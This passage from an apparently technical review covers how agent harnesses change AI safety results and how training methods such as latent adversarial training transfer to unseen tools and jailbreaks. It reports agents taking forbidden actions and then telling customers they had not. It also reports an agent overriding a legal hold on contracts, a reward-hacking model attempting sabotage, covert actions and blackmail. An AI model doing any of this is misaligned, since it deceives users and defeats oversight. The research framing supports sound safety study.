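*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) also scored executed actions, using a simulated bank. Four open-weight models handled 156 customer cases in each of five harnesses. Across all models, the share of cases handled correctly ranged only from 87.3% to 92.1% between harnesses. For Qwen3.8-flash-next, it ranged from 82.1% to 93.6%, which moved the model from last place to first. For DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the range was 1.9 percentage points. The overall test for whether harness effects differ between models was inconclusive (p = 0.07).

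Some of the bank agents' violations came from a lack of ability. The models often miscounted the days in a 14-day withdrawal period, and no harness fixed this. Adding a reviewer, a second copy of the model that could block actions, cut violations from 9.6% to 6.4% without causing more refusals of permitted requests. Huyut also found that in 26% of violations, the agent took the forbidden action and then told the customer it hadn't, so an evaluation based only on the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal.

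### How a small average can hide large effects

Gringras calculated that the harness explains 0.5% of the variance in his results, while the choice of benchmark explains 15.1%. The first figure makes the harness sound irrelevant, but it is what one would expect from a 7-point drop in one of four set-ups. Let $r_h$ be the share of safe responses in set-up $h$ and $\bar r$ the average of the four. For outcomes that are either safe or unsafe, the harness's share of the variance is roughly

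$$\frac{\tfrac14\sum_h (r_h-\bar r)^2}{\bar r(1-\bar r)} = \frac{0.00086}{0.194} \approx 0.4\%.$$

Most of the variance comes from differences between individual responses. The benchmark also accounts for a large share of the variance, mainly because some benchmarks are much harder than others. In direct calls, models safely answered 34% of the sycophancy questions and 91% of the BBQ questions. A developer can't use either share of the variance to predict how a particular harness will affect a particular model. For DeepSeek on TruthfulQA, the four set-ups differed by up to 47.5 points.

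Opposite signs make the average smaller still. If $\delta_i$ is the change for model $i$, $\bar\delta$ is the mean change and $n$ is the number of models, then

$$\frac1n\sum_i \delta_i^2 = \bar\delta^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\delta).$$

The five changes in sycophancy under map-reduce average less than half a point, but their typical size, measured by the root mean square, is 11.5 points. Almost all of the effect is variance between models.

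The experiments also tested safety in different ways. Gringras mostly asked fixed multiple-choice questions, and two of his harnesses kept each question intact. Lee and colleagues used harmful requests and an attacker that could adapt to each system, which makes a weakness in the harness more likely to show. Li and colleagues compared agents that could act with agents that mostly couldn't. These results don't contradict one another, but none gives a general figure for how much harnesses affect safety.

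### Choosing perturbations for training

A developer who wants to train across harnesses should measure each candidate change on the model they plan to train, and check the size of its effect on each task separately. An average effect near zero isn't a good reason to leave a harness out. The measurements should include adaptive attacks, because four of the five scientific harnesses looked fairly safe with most models when requests were direct.

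Some differences between harnesses, such as lost answer options, unreadable output and loose permissions, don't belong in the training set because developers can fix them in the software. Instructions and control loops are better candidates to vary during training, because changing the instructions had large effects in Gringras's experiment, while removing tools or memory had small effects in the scientific agents.

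As in the deletion task, the harness with the fewest harmful actions can be a bad reference. OpenClaw agents without skills or the meta prompt took almost no unsafe actions, but a model trained to match that behaviour would learn to do almost nothing. The direct call isn't always a good reference either. Llama 4 avoided sycophancy in only 11% of direct answers, so training its map-reduce answers to match them would make the model more sycophantic in that harness.

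Training pairs also need cases where text in the harness should change the decision. Li and colleagues wrote a meta prompt that told agents to reject instructions embedded in documents. In one task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Claude Code found a legal note saying not to amend any contracts until the clients had been notified. It recognised the note as an obstacle, classified it as an embedded instruction, and changed all five contracts.

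## Transfer to unseen tool formats and harnesses

Several teams have trained agents on a mixture of tool formats or harnesses and then tested them on others. They mostly rewarded the agent for completing a task or had it imitate correct tool calls, without a consistency loss, and they mostly measured success on harmless tasks. Their results show how far an agent's skill carries over to an unfamiliar interface. There is much less evidence on whether its safety behaviour also carries over.

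### Many schemas for one action

Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, wrote 32 equivalent tool schemas for the same 168 operations, in 12 simulated domains such as home heating and car navigation. Here are five ways to set a thermostat:

| Schema | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|
| Original | Call `set_thermostat` with a zone, a mode and a temperature |
| Fully split | Call a tool whose name includes the mode, such as `set_thermostat_mode_heat` |
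| Fully merged | Call `execute`, the only tool in the domain, with the operation's name as an argument |
| Transaction | Open a transaction, set each of the three values in a separate call, then commit |
| Schema discovery | Ask for a list of methods and their arguments, then call a general `invoke` tool |

Software translates each call back into the original action, and the agent succeeds if it carries out exactly the right actions. The syntax changes while the decision stays fixed, which is the separation needed in the customer-records example.

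Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 2,000 requests from eight of the domains. One version used only the original schema, and the other rotated through seven schemas, including the original. They also compared supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitated correct sequences of calls, with reinforcement learning (RL), in which it made its own attempts, received error messages for malformed calls, and earned rewards for correct actions. The table shows success before training and the change afterwards, in percentage points.

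| Schema | Untrained | Supervised, original only | Supervised, mixture | RL, original only | RL, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | +2 | −8 | +5 | +4 |
| Fully merged | 36% | +11 | +34 | +11 | +43 |
| Transaction | 28% | −10 | +23 | +2 | +34 |
| Schema discovery | 7% | −5 | +67 | +6 | +68 |

Training on the original schema barely improved performance on the difficult schemas, while training on the mixture recovered much of the lost performance. Supervised training on the mixture also made the model worse at the original schema, but RL did not. The wording of the requests may explain part of that difference, since the training requests were templates and the test requests were conversational. In a separate experiment with 1,000 supervised examples, conversational training requests raised average success across ten schemas from 57% to 71%.

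RL repaired schema discovery only when the model could change a lot. In runs with an earlier mixture of six schemas, success reached 75% with no penalty for moving away from the original model, but 25% with a small penalty.

Some of Liu and colleagues' additional runs contradict their conclusion that training repairs a schema only if that schema was in the training data. Supervised training on the transaction schema alone raised success on the fully merged schema from 37% to 75%, compared with 69% after supervised training on the six-schema mixture, which included the fully merged schema.

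RL on transactions alone also raised schema discovery from 7% to 49% in one run. The improvement vanished when the environment carried out malformed calls instead of rejecting them, so the model may have learned to respond to rejections, which is useful with any schema. But other settings for the same training gave much smaller gains, and most of these variations were run only once.

### New combinations and new kinds of schema change

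To test transfer directly, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of the model, with supervision, on seven schema changes and then tested it on changes left out of training.

| Test | Change from the untrained model, in points |
|---|---|
| Trained changes | +14.6 |
| New combinations of trained changes | +8.8 |
| A stronger version of a trained change | +11.2 |
| New operators | −2.4 |
| New class-level structures | +1.2 |

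The gain on new combinations of changes was about 60% of the gain on trained changes. One combination required the agent to use a transaction and to look up a reference for a value before passing it. The stronger version divided a tool's numeric range at four points, where training had used one.

The failure on "new operators" is harder to interpret. These schemas split tools by every listed value or merged related tools into small groups. Training had included splitting by one argument and merging everything, so the new operators were arguably similar to the trained ones. Training also had little room to reduce the effect of full splitting, because the untrained model scored 76% on the fully split schema and 77% on the original.

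The class-level test is more informative because it included schema discovery, where the untrained model scored only 7%. The untrained model scored 66% on the test's other schema, which put the tools of each domain, or class, behind a single tool named after it. The small average gain means the model learned little about schema discovery, unless it became much worse at the other schema. Liu and colleagues ran this test only with supervised training, so the result may not hold for RL.

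The gains from training shrank on new tasks, even with trained schemas. In the four domains kept out of training, RL on the mixture retained 65% of its gain on transactions and 71% on schema discovery. On four existing benchmarks with rewritten tools, it gained an average of 3.0 points with trained schemas and 0.3 with untrained ones. On BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, merging the tools cut the untrained model's accuracy from 33% to zero, and training recovered one point. These tests dropped malformed calls without returning an error message, so the model couldn't correct itself as it had in training.

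A developer who knows the new schema may not need to train the model at all. A one-sentence instruction explaining how to use the schema raised success by 45 points on schema discovery and 28 on the fully merged schema, but only 6 on transactions.

### Misleading names and reversed steps

In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) also found that RL led to better performance with changed tools than supervised training did. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on place lookups and simple calculations, then changed the tools in ways absent from training. Renaming the field that holds a tool's arguments had little effect on either model. Random tool names hurt the supervised model more than the RL model, as did keeping a tool's familiar name but changing its description to prohibit its use.

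Both models did badly when the test changed the order of steps. A tool that had supplied another tool's input in training now needed that tool's output instead. The documentation gave the new order, but the models often followed the old one.

Lv and colleagues then replaced 30% of the supervised training data with perturbed examples. In some, the environment gave unexpected feedback, such as a notice that a tool was obsolete. In others, a necessary tool failed with no alternative, and the right response was to stop. The rest had reworded tool names and descriptions. The first three result columns show the drop in accuracy from the unchanged setting, in points.

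| Perturbations in training | Misleading name | Redirection to another tool | Reversed order | Refusals after a fatal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4 | 45.3 | 28.0 | 0.2% |
| Unexpected feedback | 30.1 | 3.2 | 27.0 | 1.7% |
| Fatal errors | 38.9 | 36.5 | 31.7 | 99.2% |
| Reworded tools | 14.9 | 34.2 | 10.6 | 2.1% |
| All three | 4.1 | 5.3 | 9.8 | 99.6% |

The two most complete repairs don't show transfer to a new kind of change. Lv and colleagues write that they generated the training perturbations without knowledge of the test variations, but their examples of training feedback include redirection to another tool, which resembles one of the tests. The fatal-error training also resembles the fatal-error test.

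The improvement on reversed steps is better evidence of transfer. Training on reworded tool names and descriptions cut the loss from 28.0 to 10.6 points, even though rewording doesn't change which tool comes first. In both tests, a model does better if it reads the current documentation instead of relying on what it remembers from training. The benefit transferred from one kind of change to another, which Liu and colleagues didn't find in their own supervised test.

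### An agent that did worse than before training

*The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi et al., 2026) varied both the schema and the information that a harness gives the agent. The agents did simulated household chores in the text environment ALFWorld, such as heating a mug and putting it on a table. The plain harness had one-line tool descriptions. The middle harness added a list of the tools that would work at each step, and the rich harness also had longer descriptions and a note of what the agent was carrying.

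They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 in each harness with two RL algorithms. GRPO generates several attempts at a task and reinforces those that do better than the group's average. GiGPO also assigns credit to individual steps. Training used the same 13 tools throughout. Some tests renamed these tools, and others also merged them into five. The table gives success rates for the 7B model, which was always tested in the harness it was trained in.

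| Harness and algorithm | Original tools | Renamed | Renamed and merged | Untrained model, renamed and merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, GRPO | 55.6% | 54.3% | 2.7% | 13.5% |
| Plain, GiGPO | 81.0% | 74.9% | 33.2% | 13.5% |
| Middle, GRPO | 76.2% | 78.2% | 63.6% | 26.6% |
| Middle, GiGPO | 83.0% | 83.0% | 37.8% | 26.6% |
| Rich, GRPO | 77.9% | 74.8% | 53.0% | 35.8% |
| Rich, GiGPO | 86.9% | 82.5% | 69.6% | 35.8% |

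The agent trained with GRPO in the plain harness scored 10.8 points below the untrained model when the tools were renamed and merged. This is clear negative transfer, but it was unusual. Across both model sizes, ten of the 12 trained agents outscored the untrained model with the merged tools, and the other exception was only 0.2 points worse. Most agents therefore kept some of what they had learned about the chores, though they lost much of their advantage.

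When Kim and colleagues gave the merged tools to the 7B agent trained with GiGPO in the plain harness, 81.2% of its calls had an invalid format. It often used names such as `GoToLocation`, which belonged to neither schema. In the rich harness, 95.7% of the corresponding agent's calls had a valid format, though many weren't possible at that point in the task.

Kim and colleagues conclude that training with a rich, informative harness makes agents more robust to a changed schema. But the agents also had that harness during the test, with its descriptions updated to the new tools, so the comparison combines the effects of better training and better instructions at test time. The rich harness raised even the untrained model's score with the merged tools from 13.5% to 35.8%. The ranking of the harnesses also isn't consistent, since GRPO did better with the middle harness than with the rich one.

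In another experiment, which kept the original tools, Kim and colleagues trained agents in the plain harness and gave them the rich one only at test time. For the untrained 7B model, switching from the plain to the rich harness raised success from 7.4% to 29.0%. For the GRPO agent, the switch made almost no difference (55.6% and 55.4%). An agent trained in the rich harness from the start reached 77.9%.

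The GRPO agent's overall score was almost the same in both harnesses. This was a fault, because the rich harness contained useful information and the agent gained nothing from it. The GiGPO agent had less to gain. It scored 82.2% when it got the rich harness late and 86.9% when it trained with it.

Further training in the new harness can help. The 3B agent trained with GiGPO in the plain harness scored 67.6% when first tested in the rich one. Training it there with 20% of the original budget raised its score to 75.9%. The agent trained in the rich harness throughout scored 82.1%.

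### Training on one harness or several

In *OpenForge RL*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained agents inside existing harnesses instead of simplified copies. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking first with supervised learning on a stronger model's successful runs, then with RL. They trained one version only in ZeroClaw, a lightweight harness, and another on the same tasks spread across ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex. The table shows success on ClawEval, a benchmark of everyday office and personal tasks.

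| Training | ZeroClaw | OpenClaw | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 11.4% | 12.2% |
| ZeroClaw only | 46.0% | 14.7% | 16.8% |
| All three | 48.5% | 20.9% | 32.5% |

Training in ZeroClaw raised success by 13.5 points in that harness, but by only 3.3 points in OpenClaw and 4.6 in Codex, which were both unseen during training. Compared with the gains from training directly in each harness, these were about a third as large in OpenClaw and less than a quarter as large in Codex.

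The model trained on all three harnesses did better in each one, but its results don't measure transfer to an unseen harness, because none of the three was new to it. It had a small lead in ZeroClaw even though it presumably spent less of its training there. This suggests that practice in one harness can help in another, although the table gives no margins of error.

Yu and colleagues may also have labelled this model incorrectly. Its three scores are identical to those of the paper's main model, which also trained on a fourth harness, ReAct. If the two are the same model, the comparison is between training on one harness and training on four.

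In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with harnesses absent from training. They divided a harness into five components: the system prompt, tool interface, result format, management of past context, and workflow. Each component had three versions, giving $3^5 = 243$ possible harnesses. For example, one version of the tool interface replaced meaningful names with arbitrary identifiers and added tools that did nothing.

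They trained on 18 of these harnesses, chosen so that every pair of versions from two different components appeared equally often. Two components with three versions each have nine such pairs. If each pair appears $\lambda$ times, the number of harnesses is

$$N = 9\lambda.$$

The Rao bound for designs of this kind also requires $N \ge 1 + 5(3-1) = 11$. The smallest multiple of nine that satisfies it is 18, so each pair appears twice.

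The 18 test harnesses from the same set only recombined these components. Every pair of component versions had appeared in training, so only combinations of three or more were new. Any three components have 27 possible combinations of versions, so the 18 training harnesses must leave out at least nine of them. This is an easier test than going from single changes to unseen pairs, a step that the combination argument does not guarantee will work.

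Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, served as a test of transfer to new components. The table shows average success across three benchmarks of workplace and general computer tasks. Each cell lists results for the untrained model, the model trained on one harness, and the model trained on 18, in that order. PPO is another RL algorithm, which learns to predict rewards and reinforces actions that do better than predicted.

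| Model and algorithm | New combinations | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 19.3 / 31.1 / 40.9% | 24.5 / 28.6 / 37.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, PPO | 19.3 / 35.1 / 38.7% | 24.5 / 32.7 / 35.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, GRPO | 30.8 / 39.1 / 44.4% | 32.0 / 35.4 / 41.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, PPO | 30.8 / 36.3 / 41.1% | 32.0 / 36.4 / 42.6% |

In every row, training on 18 harnesses was better than training on one. In Claude Code, the advantage ranged from 2.5 to 8.7 points. Because the single-harness models also practised the tasks, this advantage comes from the variety of harnesses. Variety lowered scores very little in the harness that the single-harness model had trained on. On one benchmark, the 30B model trained with GRPO scored 59.6% in that harness after training on all 18, compared with 59.8% after training in that harness alone.

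The choice of harnesses mattered more than their number. Bai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on three harnesses that together included every version of every component. On the two benchmarks used for this comparison, training on these three improved performance in Claude Code about three quarters as much as going from one harness to 18 did. It also gave slightly better results in Claude Code than training on 18 harnesses picked at random.

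Training on all 243 harnesses was worse than training on the chosen 18, even though the 243 included the test combinations. All these runs had the same training budget, which with GRPO was 300 steps of 16 tasks, or 4,800 pairings of a task with a harness. Each harness got about 267 pairings when there were 18 harnesses, but only about 20 when there were 243. Adding harnesses can improve coverage but leave too little training on each one.

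### Why the results on new kinds of change differ

Bai and colleagues found transfer to an unfamiliar harness, while Liu and colleagues found almost none to new kinds of schema change. One reason may be that the new settings differed greatly in difficulty. The untrained model almost always failed at schema discovery, which requires a step that the original schema doesn't. The agents hadn't trained in Claude Code, but the untrained models scored slightly higher in it than in the test combinations. Practice with awkward tool names and useless tools may prepare an agent for a more conventional harness without preparing it for a new protocol.

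Liu and colleagues used supervised training for their main test of new schema changes, whereas Bai and colleagues used RL, which let the model practise recovering from its own mistakes. Bai and colleagues compared complete runs and found the largest improvements in keeping track of progress, following the required workflow and recovering from errors, which are skills an agent can use in any harness.

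Agents are therefore fairly likely to keep succeeding at tasks when changes they trained on are combined in new ways, but success is less certain with a new kind of change. The results with reversed steps and Claude Code show that training can transfer to new kinds of change, but this transfer is hard to predict from a description of the change. Even renaming, which most agents in these experiments handled well, cut the success rate of Kim and colleagues' 3B agent, trained with GRPO in the plain harness, from 56.0% to 19.7%.

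### Safety training in chat and behaviour as an agent

Of the experiments above, Lv and colleagues' came closest to measuring safety, because it tested whether an agent stopped when a task had become impossible. Their RL agent often recognised that a necessary tool had failed but invented an answer anyway. The supervised agent tended to ignore the error. Training on recoverable problems didn't fix this, and the supervised agent needed examples in which stopping was correct.

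More direct evidence comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with RL in coding environments that Anthropic had used for its own models. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave more broadly, for example by attempting sabotage when it worked in Claude Code. After safety training with chat-style prompts, it behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned on agentic tasks.

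This failure fits a coverage argument, because the safety training contained one kind of setting and the misbehaviour persisted in another. But the training had to undo bad behaviour that the model had learned while writing code, which is harder than extending good behaviour to a new setting. A model without that history might carry more of its chat behaviour over to agentic work.

MacDiarmid and colleagues found that more diverse safety training was an effective remedy. That gives developers a good reason to include agentic situations in safety training, but it is weaker evidence of transfer, because a more varied training set can work just by including situations like those in the test. Researchers could measure transfer by training a model to refuse harmful requests in some harnesses and testing it in others that differ in a known way. The design Bai and colleagues used to study task success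 would suit this well.

Such an experiment would also have to measure whether the agent can use its tools, because an agent that can't make valid calls does little harm, as with the OpenClaw agents without skills. Training across many harnesses would remove that accidental protection, so the rate of harmful actions in a new harness could rise even if the model's willingness to take them stayed the same.

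## Methods and tests that go beyond a fixed list

BCT and training on several harnesses start from changes that someone wrote down. Other methods search for harmful changes inside the network, generate prompts automatically, or teach the model the reason for a decision. Each method still depends on a choice by the developer, which limits what the training covers.

### Searching inside the network

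Adversarial training alternates between finding an input that a model handles badly and training the model to handle it. Latent adversarial training, or LAT, runs the search on the model's activations instead. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the network at one layer. The first part, $f_\theta$, turns an input $x_i$ into activations, and the second, $g_\theta$, turns the activations into an output. Training aims at

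$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big),$$

where $y_i$ is the right output and $\delta_i$ is a vector added to the activations. The inner step follows the gradient to find the $\delta_i$ that raises the loss most, and pulls it back whenever its length exceeds $\epsilon$. The outer step then updates the weights to lower the loss with that vector in place.

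The developer lists no perturbations. Coverage is a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around each training example in activation space. If a rewording $\tau$ moves the activations by at most $\epsilon$, then

$$\mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(\tau x)), y\big) \le \max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta), y\big),$$

so a low loss at the worst point of the ball implies a low loss on the reworded prompt.

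This coverage applies only to prompts in the training set, and the gradient search may miss the worst point, as gradient-based attacks did on Tramèr and Boneh's digit classifier. It also assumes that both prompts have the same number of tokens. A role-play script or a longer tool schema adds token positions that later layers can attend to, and the ball does not include those positions, however large $\epsilon$ is. For such wrappers, LAT relies on transfer, as BCT does.

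The radius is hard to interpret too. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), for instance, used LAT as a baseline with a radius of 6.0 at the embedding layer and three later layers, but we can't tell from that number which prompts it covers. Casper and colleagues say they know of no principled way to choose the radius. They still expect LAT to help, because a network represents concepts more compactly in its activations than in its inputs, so searching the activations may trigger a failure even when a prompt that causes it would be very hard to find.

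### Tests on attacks absent from training

Casper and colleagues tested an image classifier on 18 kinds of attack left out of training. Latent adversarial training (LAT) gave the best trade-offs between accuracy on clean images and under attack, and improved the area under the trade-off curve 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. Most runs of ordinary adversarial training made the classifier worse against the unseen attacks. On a text classifier tested with attacks written by people, LAT beat perturbing the word embeddings by only 1.1%.

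They also trained Llama 2 7B to produce set responses to certain trigger words, known as trojans, then trained it further on data without the triggers. LAT removed the same trojans better than embedding perturbations did on one dataset and worse on another. Both methods strengthened the trojans at some settings. The trade-off curves also overstate how well every method works, because they show the runs and checkpoints that did best on the held-out attacks, and a developer facing an unknown attack couldn't select them that way.

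That work included no jailbreaks. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, tested them with a targeted version of LAT, in which the inner search makes a chosen harmful response $\tilde y_i$ more likely:

$$\min_{\delta_i} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\, \tilde y_i\big).$$

This version still needs a list, but of harmful responses rather than jailbreak framings. An untargeted version, which doesn't need that list, did about as well against some attacks and much worse against others.

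The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3 8B. Refusal training used plain harmful requests, with a loss that favours refusals over harmful responses.

| Attack | Before | Refusal training | Refusal training with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR (another model keeps rewriting the request) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefill | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt (optimised tokens) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
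| GCG (optimised tokens) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples of compliance, with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Across the five jailbreaks, average success fell from 21.8% to 7.2% with refusal training alone and to 2.2% with LAT added. About three quarters of the improvement therefore came from training on plain requests. The LAT training also perturbed the word embeddings, so the perturbations in deeper layers may not account for all of the remaining improvement.

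*AttentionSwitch* (2026), a defence that learns which attention heads to rescale, shows a similar pattern. Training on more attack families added almost nothing. After training on plain harmful requests alone, the model rejected 96.4% of attacks on average, and adding both human-written jailbreaks and GCG attacks raised the average to 96.6%. Training on only the human-written jailbreaks gave 98.3%, and training on only GCG attacks gave 97.2%. These averages mix familiar and unfamiliar attacks, so the rejection rate for unfamiliar ones may be lower.

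### When the search keeps finding the same failure

LAT's transfer has gaps, including a large one for CodeChameleon, an attack that hides the request in code. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared four earlier LAT methods on seven attacks, scoring the harmfulness of responses from 0 to 100. On Qwen2.5-7B, the earlier methods cut the score under the GCG attack from 49.9 to between 4.0 and 6.9, but under CodeChameleon it fell only from 23.3 to between 18.9 and 20.2. The same gap appeared on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

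Chen and colleagues attribute it to the inner search, which in the earlier methods finds one vector at a time and usually leads to the same kind of harmful response, such as direct compliance. Their method looks for 64 vectors together. It adds each vector $v_k$, with strength $\lambda$, to the activations at layer 10 and records the average shift $c_k$ that this causes at layer 20 over a batch of harmful requests. The search then solves

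$$\max_{v_1,\dots,v_K} \|C\|_*, \qquad C = [c_1,\dots,c_K], \qquad \|v_k\|_2 = 1.$$

The nuclear norm $\|C\|_*$ is the sum of the matrix's singular values. It grows as the shifts become larger, more consistent across requests or more different in direction. Two shifts of length 1 give a norm of 2 if they are perpendicular, but only $\sqrt 2$ if they are identical. The outer step trains the model to refuse harmful requests under all the vectors and to keep its original responses to harmless ones.

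This method lowered the CodeChameleon score to 6.3 on Qwen, 8.3 on Llama and 8.9 on Mistral, even though training included no coding jailbreaks. After optimisation, some of the vectors produced code-like responses and others produced role-play or other languages, which supports the explanation. The models also refused more harmless requests that look harmful. Llama's refusal rate on these requests rose from 10.0% to 19.5%, compared with 27% to 38% under the four earlier methods.

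The search replaces a fixed list of framings with directions that it regenerates in every round. The developer still chooses the two layers and the strength, $\lambda$. Chen and colleagues used $\lambda = 15$ for Qwen and 1.5 for the other two models. In their sensitivity tests on Qwen, 15 gave the lowest jailbreak score. If those tests guided the choice, the attacks weren't entirely held out. Chen and colleagues describe their coverage as finite and local, since adding a vector only moves activations in a straight line from where they already are.

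### Generating the prompts automatically

Another approach still trains on a list of prompts but has a model write them. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage (inpainting). They gave it the opening of a harmful response and had it fill in a prompt that might have produced that response. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, they generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that worked best against the model they were training. They then trained the model on these prompts with adversarial perturbations of the embeddings.

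The table shows attack success on Llama 3 8B. Best-of-N tries many random alterations of a prompt, and the last column counts a behaviour as broken if any of the attacks succeeded.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| Embedding perturbations only | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
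| Generated prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| Generated prompts with embedding perturbations | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

LAT almost completely failed to transfer to inpainting prompts, which is strong evidence that many successful attack prompts lie outside a ball around the training prompts. The low inpainting rates in the last two rows are weaker evidence of transfer, because the same procedure wrote both the training and test prompts. On the other three attacks, adding generated prompts to the embedding perturbations made little difference. GCG success rose from 4% to 8%, PAIR success fell from 13% to 8%, and Best-of-N stayed at zero. Both methods also reduced the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model answered, from 66% to 46%.

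Hu and colleagues prove a bound on what the generator can miss. Let $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{pop}}$ be the average worst-case loss over the true distribution of prompts and responses, $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{diff}}$ the same average over generated prompts, and $M$ the largest possible loss. If the generator's distribution of prompts for a given response differs from the true one by at most $\varepsilon$ on average, in total variation distance, then

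$$|\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{pop}} - \mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{diff}}| \le 2M\varepsilon.$$

Total variation distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. For a loss between 0 and 1, the bound gives no information once $\varepsilon$ reaches one half, and the value of $\varepsilon$ in the theorem is assumed rather than measured. The true distribution also has to include the prompts that matter. A generator trained on existing text is unlikely to produce a tool schema that nobody has written yet.

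### Latent paraphrases

Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, adapted LAT to harmless rewording. With Llama 2 13B, they found that the paraphrase with the worst response tended to lie further than others from the original question in activation space. The rank correlation between this distance and the loss of quality was 0.36. Their method, latent adversarial paraphrasing, therefore looks for the longest perturbation that hardly changes the loss on the right answer:

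$$\max_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\mathcal{J}_\delta - \mathcal{J}_0| \le \epsilon.$$

Here $\mathcal{J}_0$ and $\mathcal{J}_\delta$ are the losses without and with the perturbation. The constraint replaces LAT's fixed ball with the region where the loss stays within $\epsilon$ of its original value. The reasoning is that a rewording with the same meaning shouldn't make the right answer much less likely. But the constraint probably excludes many of the paraphrases worth fixing, because those are the ones that make the model perform badly.

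The gains were small, as measured by how often an AI judge prefers the model's response to GPT-4's on the worst-scoring of several paraphrases of each question.

| Training | Llama 3 8B, worst | Llama 3 8B, average | Mistral 7B, worst | Mistral 7B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.4% | 15.4% | 0.0% | 12.6% |
| Written paraphrases added | 1.8% | 13.8% | 1.6% | 12.4% |
| Consistency loss on written paraphrases | 3.1% | 11.6% | 1.0% | 10.5% |
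| LAT | 2.0% | 15.0% | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Latent paraphrasing | 2.0% | 15.5% | 1.6% | 14.1% |

Latent paraphrasing had the best average on both models, but it didn't clearly beat a plain list of paraphrases on the worst case. The benchmark has only 100 questions, and in a separate comparison Fu and Barez report a worst-case rate of 5.0% for the same method on Llama 3 8B. The two worst-case results differ by more than the method's gain over ordinary fine-tuning, so the worst-case ranking means little.

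### Training on the reason for a decision

A developer can also try to teach the principle behind the right decision, hoping the model will apply it wherever it is relevant. A principle such as "don't deceive the people you work for" isn't specific to any prompt wording or tool format. The developer still has to choose the principles and the situations in which the model practises them, and the model has to recognise when a principle applies.

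In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about a set of written principles before responding. The principles prohibit covert actions, such as withholding or distorting task-relevant information. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training environments, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% before this training to 0.4% after it.

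The result is seriously confounded because the models' reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. If training partly taught the models to behave well when they suspect a test, their behavior would improve on all 26 evaluations, even though the content was new, but might not improve in real use.

Anthropic's *teaching claude why* tested the model in scenarios where an earlier Claude model had resorted to blackmail. Training on examples of an assistant giving admirable reasons for good behaviour worked better than training on examples of the behaviour alone. The researchers settled on training data very different from the evaluation, because improvement from such data is better evidence that the training will carry over elsewhere. In these conversations, a user could reach a reasonable goal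 by breaking norms or evading oversight, and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) similarly rewards general beneficial traits and reports better behaviour across domains, evaluation formats and adversarial prompts.

Another Anthropic experiment isolates the effect of the stated reason. Anthropic trained models on documents about different specifications of their values, then fine-tuned them on identical examples of cheese preferences. On unseen subjects such as art and transport, each model's preferences followed the values in its own specification. As with the two toy models, the same training data had different effects from different starting points, but here the developer chose the starting point, which offers some control over what fine-tuning teaches. Anthropic calls this a toy demonstration, and preferences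 are easier to extend than restraint under pressure.

### How many harnesses a test must include

Every training method needs testing, and the number of possible harnesses grows very quickly with the number of design choices. Suppose a harness involves ten choices, such as the tool schema, the result format and the way it shortens old context, and each choice has four options. That gives $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ possible harnesses, of which only $10 \times 3 = 30$ differ from a given default in exactly one choice.

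Testing those 30 is enough if the effects of the choices add up. Let $s(h)$ be the log-odds of a harmful action in harness $h$, and $e_j(h_j)$ the effect of option $h_j$ for choice $j$, with the default options set to zero. The condition is

$$s(h) = s_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{10} e_j(h_j).$$

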